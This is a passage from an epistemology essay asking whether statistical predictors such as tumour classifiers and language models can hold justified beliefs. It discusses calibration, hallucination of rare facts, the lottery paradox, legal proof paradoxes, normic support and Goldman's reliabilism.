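# Can a statistical predictor hold justified beliefs?

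## What do prediction, belief and justification mean here?

A statistical predictor is a system that uses regularities in data to map inputs to outputs or probabilities. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems and programs that read medical scans are predictors in this sense, and so are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many predictors are right most of the time. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief, have long disputed whether that is enough to make a belief justified. The question is sharp for predictors because their training gives them regularities to go on. There is also a prior doubt about whether such systems believe anything at all.

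### How a predictor learns

*Machine learning in medicine* (Sidey-Gibbons and Sidey-Gibbons, 2019) illustrates the steps with the task of predicting whether a breast lump is cancerous from cells drawn out with a fine needle. The data set has 699 samples with known diagnoses, 458 benign and 241 malignant. Each sample is scored from 1 to 10 on nine features, or measured characteristics, such as the thickness of the clump of cells and the uniformity of cell size. The researchers randomly split 683 of the samples into 456 for training and 227 for testing.

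The simplest of their three models is a form of logistic regression. It multiplies each feature $x$ by a weight $w$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{malignant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_9x_9)}}$$

Training gradually adjusts the weights until the probabilities are as close as possible to the known diagnoses. The researchers then apply the formula to the test samples, with the diagnoses withheld, and compare its predictions with the actual diagnoses. A probability above 0.5 normally counts as "malignant", though a hospital more concerned about missed cancers than false alarms could lower the threshold. The three models classified between 94% and 96% of the test samples correctly.

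Such a predictor can be very simple. Wolberg, Street and Mangasarian (1995), in *Wisconsin Diagnostic Breast Cancer (WDBC)*, describe one they built from a different set of 569 samples. It is a single plane, defined by four numbers, that separates benign samples from malignant ones in a space of three measurements. They estimated its accuracy at 97.5%, and by November 1995 it had correctly diagnosed 176 new patients in a row.

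A language model is a predictor trained to continue text. At each point in a document, it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training penalizes it by $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so the model minimizes its total penalty by giving more probability to the tokens that tend to come next. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that correspond to the weights in the medical formula.

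*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes every stage of training for a current family of models from Swiss public institutions. The first generation trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, and the new one continued with another 2 to 4 trillion, this time including images and audio. That stage produces a system that continues text. To make it answer questions, the developers trained it on millions of example conversations, then rewarded it for answers that a program could check, then trained it on pairs of responses in which one was better. The finished models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which raised the smaller model's mathematics results by up to 20 points. They can also call tools. In the developers' example, a user asks about the weather in Bern, the model sends the city's name to a weather service, and its reply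 repeats the reading it receives, so the answer has a different basis from one produced from the parameters alone.

### Belief, credence and calibration

Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes belief as roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case. Philosophers often call this "outright belief" to distinguish it from thinking something probable. Someone who considered Hillary Clinton the favourite in 2016, but saw a real chance that she would lose, did not believe outright that she would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) describes outright belief as closer to a commitment, or to being sure.

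A credence is a degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson gives herself a credence of about 0.8 that she will go to the gym later in the day, and one just below 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. Philosophers disagree about how credence relates to outright belief. Some hold that an outright belief is a credence above some threshold. Others hold that a credence is a belief about probability, so that being 0.5 confident of heads is believing that heads has a probability of 0.5. Still others hold that neither attitude reduces to the other. The medical classifier's output of 0.96 looks something like a credence, and the 0.5 cut-off converts it into the word "malignant". Whether crossing a cut-off could ever amount to believing that the patient has cancer depends on which of these views is correct.

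Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and a 20% chance on another 50. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated if it rains on 70 of the 100 days and on 10 of the 50. The strict requirement is that the match should hold at every probability the forecaster uses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this requirement to work by Dawid in 1982.

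A predictor can be calibrated without any insight into what it predicts. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated without ever looking at the sky. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model can pass their own, weaker test of calibration by giving every possible string the same probability, which takes no knowledge of the language. They also argue that training on text tends to produce calibrated models, and that later reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make them less calibrated.

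### Knowledge and justification

Under the traditional analysis of knowledge, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification requirement rules out lucky guesses. If William feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but not knowledge.

Most epistemologists now think that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, because of cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot that nobody could tell from a real dog by eye, but a real dog is hidden a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true, and he has good reason to trust his eyes, yet he doesn't seem to know it. Without the hidden dog, his belief would be false but just as justified.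 Justification therefore needs to be treated separately from knowledge, and the question about predictors is primarily about justification.

"Justification" has two uses. Propositional justification means having good enough grounds to believe something, whether or not one believes it. Doxastic justification applies to a belief that someone holds in the right way. For example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, but she ignores it and believes the neighbourhood is dangerous only because she saw a black cat cross the street. She has propositional justification for her belief, but the belief is not doxastically justified.

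On the usual account, as Silva and Oliveira describe it in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, a belief is doxastically justified when the believer has sufficient reasons for it and holds it in a way that connects appropriately with those reasons. Most epistemologists call this connection basing, meaning that the belief rests on the reasons. A belief can be based on good reasons and still not be doxastically justified, as in a case they take from John Turri. Two jurors know the same facts about a defendant, including that he had threatened the victim and that his fingerprints covered the weapon. Both infer from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Proper judges that the facts make guilt overwhelmingly likely, while Miss Improper accepts that they do because of a tea-leaf reading. Only Miss Proper's belief is doxastically justified. A predictor could fail in a comparable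 way if its inputs included all the right measurements but it reached its output through an irrelevant one.

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, which usually means the believer's mental states or whatever the believer can discover by reflection. Evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence, are usually internalists. Externalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains, allow outside facts to matter too. Reliabilists, for example, propose testing whether the process that produced a belief yields mostly true beliefs.

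### Three questions

People tend to conflate three questions when they discuss what an AI system "knows": whether the predictor believes anything, whether such a belief would be justified, and whether a person who relies on the predictor is justified in believing its output. The answers can differ. A thermometer believes nothing, yet someone who reads a good one has a justified belief about the temperature. A patient who trusts a diagnostic program because its logo looks professional is not justified in believing its diagnosis, however good the program is.

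Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, found that research on language models treats these concepts loosely. Researchers commonly say a model knows a fact, such as the capital of Germany, if it correctly fills in the blank in a sentence about it, although a model can answer Berlin for one wording and Hamburg for another. The paper lists several things that might serve as a model's justification: a link from the output back to training documents, written reasoning, citations, or the probability that a calibrated model assigns. It leaves open which of these is good enough. Some seem better suited to justifying the user's belief than the model's. Tracing an answer to its training documents afterwards gives a researcher a reason to believe it, but doesn't change the state the model was in when it answered.

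Whether predictors have beliefs is logically the first question, but it is also the hardest of the three to settle, and most of the philosophy of justification can proceed without an answer. We therefore start by assuming that predictors have states enough like beliefs to assess, and ask whether those states could be justified. We test this assumption later.

### Five cases

Five cases recur in this report. The simplest is a *constant guesser*, which always gives the most common answer. On the 699 breast samples, it would answer "benign" every time, be right about 66% of the time, and miss every cancer. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, it would be right 99.9% of the time.

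The *tumour classifier*'s output depends on the measurements of the individual sample, and it is right about 95% of the time. For the rare disease, a classifier with that accuracy would score worse than the constant guesser, even though the guesser uses no information about the patient.

The *famous fact* is a language model's correct answer when asked for Einstein's birthday. We may suppose that the date appears in thousands of its training documents. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts like this. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) measured the effect of repetition on nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. For each question, they counted the training documents they could find that contained the answer in a relevant context. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents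 as on questions with five or fewer.

The same model may answer just as fluently when asked for an obscure birthday. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in autumn. Their mathematical analysis ties such errors to facts that follow no pattern and occur exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, a calibrated model that has had only its initial training on text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Larger models have not removed the problem. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes persistent failures on rarely mentioned facts. Sometimes the date will be right, perhaps because it appeared in a single obituary in the training data, but the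 wording of the answer need not reveal this.

In the *open source* case, the model answers with a document in its input or supplies a proof that a separate program has checked step by step. Gu and colleagues tested the document version by giving their models a passage of about 200 words that contained the answer. On questions taken from Google searches, the accuracy of the models with about 2 billion parameters rose from 20–25% to 47–52% and depended less on how often the answer had occurred in training. The passages came from the models' own training text, so the gain came from having the words in the input when answering.

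## Why might a very high probability fail to justify belief?

When a disease is rare enough, a constant guesser that answers "healthy" for every patient is right more often than a classifier that examines each one. If justification required only high probability, the guesser's answer would also be better justified. Martin Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, calls this view the risk minimisation conception of justification. It holds that a person is justified in believing a claim when their evidence makes it probable enough, and that their justification increases with that probability.

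The view that justification requires only a low risk of error is attractive because most epistemologists accept that a belief can be justified without being certain. If justification doesn't require removing all risk of error, what could it require except keeping the risk small? Smith admits that he may not have an adequate answer, and he tries to develop one in his book.

Philosophers call evidence merely statistical when it bears on an individual case only through frequencies or odds. The objection to the view, in its simplest form, is that such evidence never justifies outright belief, however good the odds.

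### The lottery paradox

The standard example is a lottery. In *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, Smith imagines holding a ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. The draw is over, but he hasn't heard the result. The probability that his ticket has lost is 0.9999. If this justifies him in believing that it has lost, he is equally justified in believing the same of each of the others, since his ticket is no different from them. It follows from these beliefs that every ticket has lost, but he knows that one of them won.

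The last step relies on a principle called closure: anyone who justifiably believes some premises, and competently deduces a conclusion from them, justifiably believes the conclusion. Closure sounds almost too obvious to state, yet it fits badly with the idea that justification is high probability. The probability that the first $k$ tickets have all lost is

$$1 - \frac{k}{10{,}000}$$

which is 0.9998 for two tickets, 0.5 for 5,000 and 0 for the whole lottery. Each added ticket brings a tiny risk of error, and the risks add up. A stricter standard for justification doesn't help. For any threshold $t$ below 1, a lottery with more than $1/(1-t)$ tickets brings the paradox back. If the threshold is 0.99999, that takes just over 100,000 tickets.

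Henry Kyburg and Richard Foley respond by rejecting closure. They accept that each lottery belief is justified but deny that anyone may combine them all into a single belief. The preface paradox gives this view some independent support. A careful author believes every statement in her book, but she also sensibly believes that the book contains a mistake somewhere. The drawback of rejecting closure is that someone could justifiably believe every premise of an argument, see that the argument is valid, and still not be justified in believing its conclusion.

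Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan and Smith deny instead that lottery beliefs are justified. Gilbert Harman and Thomas Kroedel have defended a compromise that lets a person believe that some tickets have lost, but not too many at once. Smith objects that one lottery belief could then be less justified than another with the same evidence, merely because the person formed it later.

Talking about credences instead of beliefs avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't show which step in the reasoning about belief was wrong. Smith can consistently give each ticket a 0.9999 chance of having lost and give zero chance to all of them having lost. He agrees that these are the right credences, but every solution above is compatible with them.

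### Four arguments against lottery beliefs

The wish to save closure can't by itself settle whether lottery beliefs are justified, but at least one comparison challenges risk minimisation without relying on closure. Smith adapts it from Nelkin in *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*. In his example, he has set up his laptop so that a random number generator picks the background colour each time it starts, with one value in a million giving red and the rest giving blue. He switches it on in a library and walks away before the screen lights up. At another desk he sees that his friend Bruce's laptop has a blue background.

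If asked, he can simply say that Bruce's screen is blue, but he ought to say that his own is almost certainly blue and that he hasn't looked. Yet the claim about his own screen is more probable, because the chance that he is hallucinating or has suddenly gone colour-blind, though small, is presumably greater than the one-in-a-million chance that his own screen isn't blue. No probability threshold could count the claim about Bruce's screen as justified and exclude the claim about his own. A defender of risk minimisation therefore has to reject the judgement that only the claim about Bruce's screen is justified.

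In *Four Arguments*, Smith looks for general principles that would explain such judgements. He starts from a point most philosophers accept, that nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost. The belief might still be justified, because justified beliefs often fall short of knowledge. Someone who sees what looks like a red wall is justified in believing that it is red, even if the wall is white and lit by a hidden red lamp. But in that case something unusual has interfered, and the belief would have been knowledge if the light had been normal and the wall red. The same is true of beliefs based on a clear memory of leaving the car keys on the kitchen table, or on a colleague's word that a meeting starts at two. In the lottery, nothing has interfered. The draw was fair and the ticket did lose, but Smith still doesn't know that it lost. He concludes that a justified belief must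 at least be a candidate for knowledge, and that a lottery belief isn't one.

This seems the most persuasive of Smith's arguments, though it isn't decisive. The principle is a generalisation from perception, memory and testimony, so anyone who thinks odds can justify belief will object that it leaves out the kind of evidence in dispute. It also needs careful wording, because a student who believes a false theorem stated in a good textbook seems justified, even though belief in a mathematical falsehood could not be knowledge in any circumstances. Smith could reply that textbooks are at least the kind of source that can provide knowledge.

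Another argument appeals to surprise. If a belief is justified, Smith says, the believer ought to be surprised to learn that it is false. But improbable events often shouldn't surprise anyone. If someone rolls a 12-sided die, a 10-sided die and a 6-sided die, the probability that they show 11, 7 and 4 respectively is only 1 in 720, but that result wouldn't be surprising, because the dice had to land somehow. Similarly, it isn't surprising if a stranger wins the lottery with ticket 6255, because some ticket had to win. Smith would probably feel astonished if his own ticket won. But he has no better reason to believe that his ticket lost than that ticket 6255 did, so either both beliefs are justified or neither is.

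The strength of this argument depends on what "surprising" means. If it only means improbable, any particular ticket's win is surprising and the argument fails. If it means calling for an explanation, the argument comes close to Smith's own theory of justification, normic support, and is less independent of that theory than it first appears.

In his argument from risk, Smith accepts that justification is about controlling the risk of error, but denies that probability is the only measure of risk. Very little would have had to change for ticket 5472 to win; a harder spin of the barrel might have been enough. For the belief about the red wall to be false, the viewer's eyesight would have had to fail or someone would have had to install trick lighting. So a belief can have a tiny probability of error and still come close to being false. But it's unclear why closeness should matter so much. Someone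 who wants to avoid false beliefs has good reason to choose a one-in-10,000 risk of an error that could easily have happened over a one-in-100 risk of an error that would take a strange chain of events.

The remaining argument is that justification should be resilient. A person with good grounds for a belief shouldn't usually switch to the opposite belief because one stranger contradicts them. Smith suggests a rough measure of resilience, which is how many passers-by would have to disagree before the belief was no longer justified. Now suppose he overhears a stranger say that ticket 5472 won. He is immediately justified in believing that it did, just as much as he would be in believing the stranger's next remark, that the lottery has run for ten years. The odds against the ticket don't weaken his justification for believing the stranger, which suggests that they never justified him in believing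 the ticket had lost.

Here a defender of lottery beliefs has a good reply, because ordinary probability theory predicts the same thing. Suppose that strangers who pass on the winning number get it right 95% of the time, and otherwise name a losing ticket at random. After hearing the remark, the probability that ticket 5472 won is

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times \frac{0.05}{9{,}999}} = 0.95$$

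The long odds cancel out, because a mistaken stranger would have been very unlikely to name that particular number. His remark is therefore extremely strong evidence, which can overturn even a well-supported belief. The result changes if the stranger only answers yes or no. Suppose he answers such questions correctly 95% of the time, and says yes when someone asks whether ticket 5472 won. The probability that it won rises only to about 0.2%, so the belief that it lost survives. Smith treats resilience as a rough guide to justification, but in this case resilience seems to depend on the kind of report the believer happens to hear.

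### Prisoners and gatecrashers

The objection feels stronger when the belief is about a person. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, quotes a case that the legal scholar Charles Nesson published in 1979. A prison yard holds a guard and 25 identically dressed prisoners. A witness, too far away to recognise faces, sees one prisoner hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The man in the shed then rejoins the others, and nobody can tell which of them he is. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.96, but most scholars think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis. A larger group, in which 999 out of 1,000 prisoners are guilty, doesn't obviously make convicting him more acceptable.

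Smith contrasts two kinds of evidence in a similar case. A hundred people attended a concert, but the organisers sold only one ticket. Joe was there, so it is 99% probable that he got in without paying. Most people would hesitate to tell his employer that he is a gatecrasher, and courts in many places wouldn't accept the figure as proof. If the evidence were instead a witness who says she saw Joe climb the fence, people would normally accept her word and repeat it, and it could be enough for a court. Yet witnesses lie and make mistakes, so her word probably leaves a greater than 1% chance that he is innocent.

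These cases are complicated by the difference between refusing to convict someone and refusing to believe that he is guilty. Trials also involve considerations of fairness that have nothing to do with evidence. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, discuss a version with 100 prisoners, 99 of them guilty. It would be unfair to single out one of them for punishment when the evidence against all 100 is identical, but Steele and Colyvan don't find the idea of convicting all 100 especially objectionable.

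Experiments also give mixed results. In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells found that mock jurors were reluctant to hold a defendant liable on bare statistics, even when they would accept testimony with no more probative value. But in a 1996 follow-up using a civil case of this kind, Edward Wright and colleagues found that mock jurors were unwilling to find the defendant liable when the probability was 80%, while most were willing when it was 99.9%. This counts against the view that the reluctance reflects a principle that no probability is high enough.

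### What people say about lotteries

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, asked about belief directly. They recruited 500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed answers from 437 of them. In their first survey, a man called Harry has a lottery ticket and has missed the news. He remembers that the chance of winning is 1 in 14 million and believes his ticket has lost. Participants said whether he was justified and how confident they were in their answer. In another version, he has watched the results on the news. In another, he watches them and then learns that the newsreader had a one-in-a-million chance of getting them wrong.

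| Harry's evidence | Participants who called his belief justified | Of these, totally confident |
|---|---|---|
| Odds only | 83% | 44% |
| News report | 96% | 85% |
| News report with a known chance of error | 89% | 52% |

People trusted the news more than the odds, but a large majority thought that the odds were enough to justify belief. Jonathan Sutton, who identifies justified belief with knowledge, had suggested that people give this answer because they confuse believing that a ticket has lost with believing that it has very probably lost. Ebert and colleagues tested this by asking one group about two co-owners of a ticket, Harry, who believes that it has very likely lost, and Jennifer, who believes that it has lost. Drawing attention to the difference had no significant effect. In this group, 82% said that the odds alone justified the outright belief, compared with 84% of those who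 saw only the original question.

The second survey also asked about knowledge, and specified that Harry's ticket had in fact lost. In a raffle with a 1-in-10,000 chance of winning, 82% said he was justified in believing it had lost and 14% said he knew it. In an imaginary "universal lottery" with a chance of 1 in $10^{80}$, the figures were 97% and 17%. Longer odds made people more likely to call the belief justified, but made no significant difference to whether they called it knowledge. A story about what had happened did make people more likely to call it knowledge. When participants read that the Mafia had rigged a lottery, reducing Harry's chance from 1 in 14 million to 1 in 100 million, 24% said he knew he had lost, compared with 17% when the odds were 1 in 100 million without the Mafia.

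Ordinary judgement therefore supports Smith's premise that lottery beliefs aren't knowledge, but goes against his conclusion that they aren't justified. Ebert and colleagues point out that philosophers who reject lottery beliefs seldom claim that intuition supports them. Participants may also have taken "justified" to mean something like "reasonable", which is weaker than what epistemologists mean. Still, the case against lottery beliefs has to rest on argument, and in particular on an account of what justification requires beyond a high probability.

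### What might bare statistics lack?

A high probability may fail to justify belief because the evidence lacks a causal link to the individual case. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) considered a taxi accident in which the known facts make it 0.6 probable that the taxi belonged to the company Red Cab. According to Krauss, she proposed that evidence about an individual must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact it supports, so that it in some sense guarantees that fact. If a witness reports a red taxi, she does so partly because the taxi was red. But the number of red taxis in town doesn't depend on which taxi had the accident.

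Sometimes the individual does cause the statistic. In *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, Blome-Tillmann recalls his own example, in which the defendant's gatecrashing led the other gatecrashers to sneak in. The defendant's guilt then partly explains why most of the audience hadn't paid. But the court doesn't know this, and its evidence seems just as inadequate as before. Thomson could say that this isn't an appropriate causal connection, but she would then need to explain which connections are appropriate without relying on our verdicts about the cases.

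David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher appeal to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer wouldn't hold it if it were false. If Joe had paid for his ticket, the witness wouldn't have reported seeing him on the fence, so nobody would have believed on her word that he hadn't paid. But the proportion of gatecrashers would have been almost the same, so anyone relying on it would still have believed he hadn't paid. They also connect sensitivity with incentives. If courts relied on statistics alone, a member of a mostly non-paying crowd would be liable whether or not he paid, so the law would give him no reason to pay.

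That is a good reason for courts to care about sensitivity, but justified belief can't require it. Suppose someone hallucinates a red wall when the wall in front of them is green. Their belief that it is red seems justified, but it isn't sensitive, because they hold it even though it is false. The defendant who set off the gatecrashing presents the opposite problem. If he had stayed at home, nobody else would have climbed in and there would have been no statistic to rely on, so the court's belief in his guilt is sensitive even though its evidence is only a proportion.

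Duncan Pritchard, who has since made a related argument about generative AI, prefers safety. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. Smith defines this using possible worlds, or ways things might have gone. Evidence is safe evidence for a claim if the claim is true in all the worlds very like ours in which the evidence holds. The lottery belief isn't safe, because a world in which ticket 5472 is drawn is very like ours. An ordinary belief that a wall is red is safe, because worlds with trick lighting or sudden colour-blindness are less like ours.

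Smith uses the hallucination against safety too. When the wall is green, the belief that it is red is false in the actual world, and no world is closer than the actual one. So the belief isn't safe, but it is still justified. Nesson's yard raises a different difficulty for safety. Suppose the prisoner on trial had planned the attack for months and could not easily have stayed out of it. Then the belief that he is guilty is true in all the nearby worlds, although the evidence is still only that 24 out of 25 prisoners took part. Pritchard's supporters can reply that the same way of forming the belief could easily have led to a false belief about another prisoner, but then they have to say which beliefs count as formed in the same way.

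Smith's own proposal, normic support, replaces closeness with normality. Evidence normically supports a claim if the claim is true in all the most normal worlds in which the evidence holds. Smith also puts the idea in terms of explanation: if the evidence holds and the claim is false, that calls for more explanation than if both are true. When a wall looks red and isn't, something about the lighting or the observer must explain the error. The wall's appearance therefore supports the belief that it is red even if the observer is hallucinating, so the theory avoids the problem with safety. But if ticket 5472 wins against the odds, no such explanation is needed, so the odds don't normically support the belief that it will lose.

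Normic support also fits the contrast between the statistics about Joe and the witness's testimony. If the witness says she saw Joe climb the fence and he didn't, something must have gone wrong, such as a lie or a mistake. If 99 out of 100 people gatecrashed and Joe is the exception, nothing has gone wrong, because someone had to be.

The theory also preserves closure. If a person has normic support for each of a thousand claims, they have it for all thousand together, even though it may be very likely that at least one is false. Smith therefore accepts that people may sometimes be justified in believing things that are very unlikely on their evidence. Some readers will think this is worse than giving up closure.

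Blome-Tillmann argues that statistics can provide normic support. Climate change threatens 98% of insect species but not the bark beetle, and this exception calls for an explanation. He thinks the lottery and the concert are different because they involve random selection. If someone picks an insect at random and gets a bark beetle, the pick needs no explanation.

He then describes a courtroom case without random selection. A thousand people attend a bullfight, but only 300 have paid. Leaflets in the arena show that opponents of bullfighting organised the gatecrashing. One attendee, Luis, is a 22-year-old political science student. In surveys, 86% of people in their early twenties and 83% of people with a background in social science or the humanities disapprove of bullfighting. If Luis gatecrashed, it was presumably to protest. If he paid, his attendance would need some other explanation,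 such as a sister performing. So the evidence normically supports the claim that he gatecrashed, but it would still be wrong to find him liable.

How serious this is depends on how unusual Luis's presence is. About one young person in seven doesn't disapprove of bullfighting, so a student who bought a ticket may not need much explaining. The beetle is a more convincing example, but it concerns a species, and it's less clear that it would be wrong to believe something about a species on such evidence. A deeper problem is that Smith relies on intuitions about what calls for explanation, and these are uncertain in cases that matter. One such case is the constant guesser, which calls every patient healthy. A patient with a one-in-a-thousand disease has something abnormal about them, and doctors will look for a cause. Considered in that way, "healthy" has normic support for every patient. But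 if someone picks a patient at random from the population, it needs no explanation that the patient is one of the few who are ill. Whether the same answer about the same patient has normic support therefore seems to depend on how the case is described.

### Replies in defence of statistics

Bare statistics may still lack something, but the failure of each proposal makes it reasonable to ask whether the original judgements were right. Krauss thinks statistical evidence should be enough for a verdict. He is willing to grant that it lacks some property that knowledge requires, but he wants a reason to think that juries need knowledge, since discounting good evidence leads to more mistakes, many of which harm victims and plaintiffs. He doubts that anyone at risk of a wrongful conviction would prefer a court that keeps errors remote to one that makes fewer of them.

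Krauss also shows that courts rely on statistics more than philosophers tend to admit. When no one can tell which company made the pill that harmed a patient, American courts have made manufacturers pay in proportion to their market share. Courts have also accepted statistical proof in hiring discrimination cases. Krauss suggests a similar remedy for the gatecrashers. If 501 out of 1,000 people owe a dollar each, the organisers could collect about 50 cents from everyone instead of winning 1,000 separate lawsuits for a dollar.

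These arguments are about verdicts. A court can have good reasons to make a company pay without anyone believing that this company made the pill, and dividing the damages by market share suggests that nobody does believe it. DNA evidence is a harder case for the objection. Appellate courts in the United States have uniformly refused to rule out convictions based on a DNA match alone, even when police found the suspect only by searching a database. Smith acknowledges that a standard of proof based on normic support would block such convictions. Enoch and Fisher, however, deny that a DNA match is like the odds in a lottery, because the best explanation of the match is that the defendant left the sample, whereas Joe's guilt doesn't explain why 99 people failed to pay. If they are right, evidence doesn't become merely statistical because someone has calculated how often it misleads. That would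 help the case for the tumour classifier, which has a known error rate but works from the patient's own cells.

Steele and Colyvan offer a different explanation, which is that in real cases a probability comes from a statistical model, and the model may be wrong. They discuss John Puckett, who was convicted of a 1972 murder after police compared DNA from the scene with 338,000 profiles and found one match. An expert testified that a random person had a 1-in-1.1-million chance of matching. On that figure, the match was about 1.1 million times more likely if Puckett was the source than if he wasn't. But this assumes that nobody contaminated the sample and that the laboratory made no mistakes. If such errors had, say, a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a false match, the ratio would fall to about 1,000. The expert's figure would then hardly affect the ratio, because a false match through error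 would be so much more likely than a coincidental one.

Steele and Colyvan hold that all evidence is open to doubts of this sort. Bare statistics are an extreme case because they depend entirely on one model, whose precise output makes the doubts easy to forget. This is a sensible explanation of why people distrust statistics in court, and it requires only ordinary probability. It also applies to predictors. A classifier that was 95% accurate on its test samples may do worse at a hospital with different patients, and its output may not reveal this. But the account doesn't explain the lottery case, because Smith knows how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair, so there is no doubtful model. Steele and Colyvan themselves don't expect their account to extend easily to the lottery paradox.

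A further reply is that some merely statistical evidence can justify belief, even though the odds in an ordinary lottery do not. Imagine a lottery machine that scans handwritten numbers, sends every odd number to a pile of losers, and then draws the winner at random from the rest. Very occasionally it misreads an odd number as even. Someone with an odd-numbered ticket seems justified in believing that it has lost, although a small chance of winning remains, as in the ordinary lottery. Something similar may hold for evidence about people. Suppose a phone disappears from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. It seems wrong to believe that Jake took it just because men in his community steal phones ten times as often as women. Believing it seems more reasonable if he has stolen phones regularly for years, even if the probability that he took this one is no higher.

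The proposed explanation appeals to proper functioning. The machine's designers built it to reject odd numbers, so an odd ticket loses because the machine is working as designed. The ordinary lottery has no such tendency to reject ticket 5472. The proposal is that when evidence supports a claim only by making it highly probable, believing the claim is rational if and only if two conditions hold. It must be rational to believe that the thing in question has a tendency of this kind to behave as claimed, and the evidence must justify a high credence that it has done so in this case. The explanation fits Jake's case less neatly. It assumes that an agent who is working properly does what he chooses to do, and that Jake has a standing tendency to choose theft.

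This also suggests how statistics could provide normic support, since a malfunction calls for explanation. A classifier trained to separate malignant samples from benign ones looks more like the sorting machine than like a random draw. The emphasis on purpose has a strange consequence, though. If a machine that behaved in exactly the same way had come together by accident, then on this account nobody would be justified in believing that it had rejected an odd ticket, only in being very confident that it had. Defenders accept this because they don't find it so strange to withhold belief about a machine with such a history. Others may suspect that justification depends on how reliably the machine sorts the tickets, not on its purpose.

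### What the objection leaves standing

The objection is compatible with being very confident that a ticket has lost, and Smith thinks that a credence of 0.9999 is exactly right. If the ticket turns out to have won, someone who believed outright that it had lost must admit a mistake, but someone who only gave it a 0.9999 chance of having lost need not. Smith compares the lottery with a die that has rolled out of sight. A credence of 1/6 that the die shows a one is justified because nothing favours any face over the others, and that credence should change once someone looks. A credence can be a good response to a lack of information, but Smith thinks a belief cannot.

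He also allows outright beliefs about the odds themselves. A person who knows the number of tickets can know, and so justifiably believe, that ticket 5472 has very probably lost. In the first survey by Ebert and colleagues, 94% of participants agreed that this more cautious belief was justified, and the figure was the same whether Harry had heard the news or knew only the odds.

Lara Buchak, whose work Krauss discusses, argues that probabilities can't replace beliefs when we blame people. On her view, blaming someone is appropriate only if we believe that they did wrong, and a high credence isn't enough. A person could then be 96% confident that a particular prisoner helped to kill the guard and still be in no position to blame him. Krauss replies that a high enough credence might make blame appropriate.

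Whether the objection applies to a predictor therefore depends on the form of its output. It may apply to the verdict "malignant", or to the plain date that a language model gives for an obscure birthday, but it doesn't apply to the tumour classifier's probabilities. Even a probability needs grounds, though. Smith's 0.9999 is justified because he knows how many tickets there are and that the draw was fair, and a predictor could produce the same figure without comparable grounds.

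## Is a high rate of true outputs enough for justification?

Martin Smith's confidence that his ticket has lost rests on facts he knows about the lottery. Reliabilists think that a believer can be justified without knowing such facts, as long as the process that produced the belief mostly produces true beliefs. This makes reliabilism the theory of justification most favourable to predictors, since developers train and test predictors for a high rate of true outputs.

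### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Because reliability comes in degrees, so does justification. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away is better justified in believing that it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away. Goldman set no exact threshold for how reliable a process must be, and he allowed that a reliable process can sometimes produce a false but justified belief.

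Goldman's theory has two principles. Under the base principle, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that doesn't start from other beliefs, such as perception. Inference needs a separate principle, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if it mostly produces true beliefs when its input beliefs are true. An inferred belief is justified if the inference was conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were themselves justified.

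Whether a belief is justified therefore depends on its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Sally, who read last year in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She still believes it but has forgotten where she read it. Her belief seems justified, but it would be much less justified if she had read the same story in an untrustworthy publication, even if she couldn't now tell the difference. A language model that gives Einstein's birthday is in a similar position because it answers without the documents it learned from, and on Goldman's theory this doesn't count against the answer.

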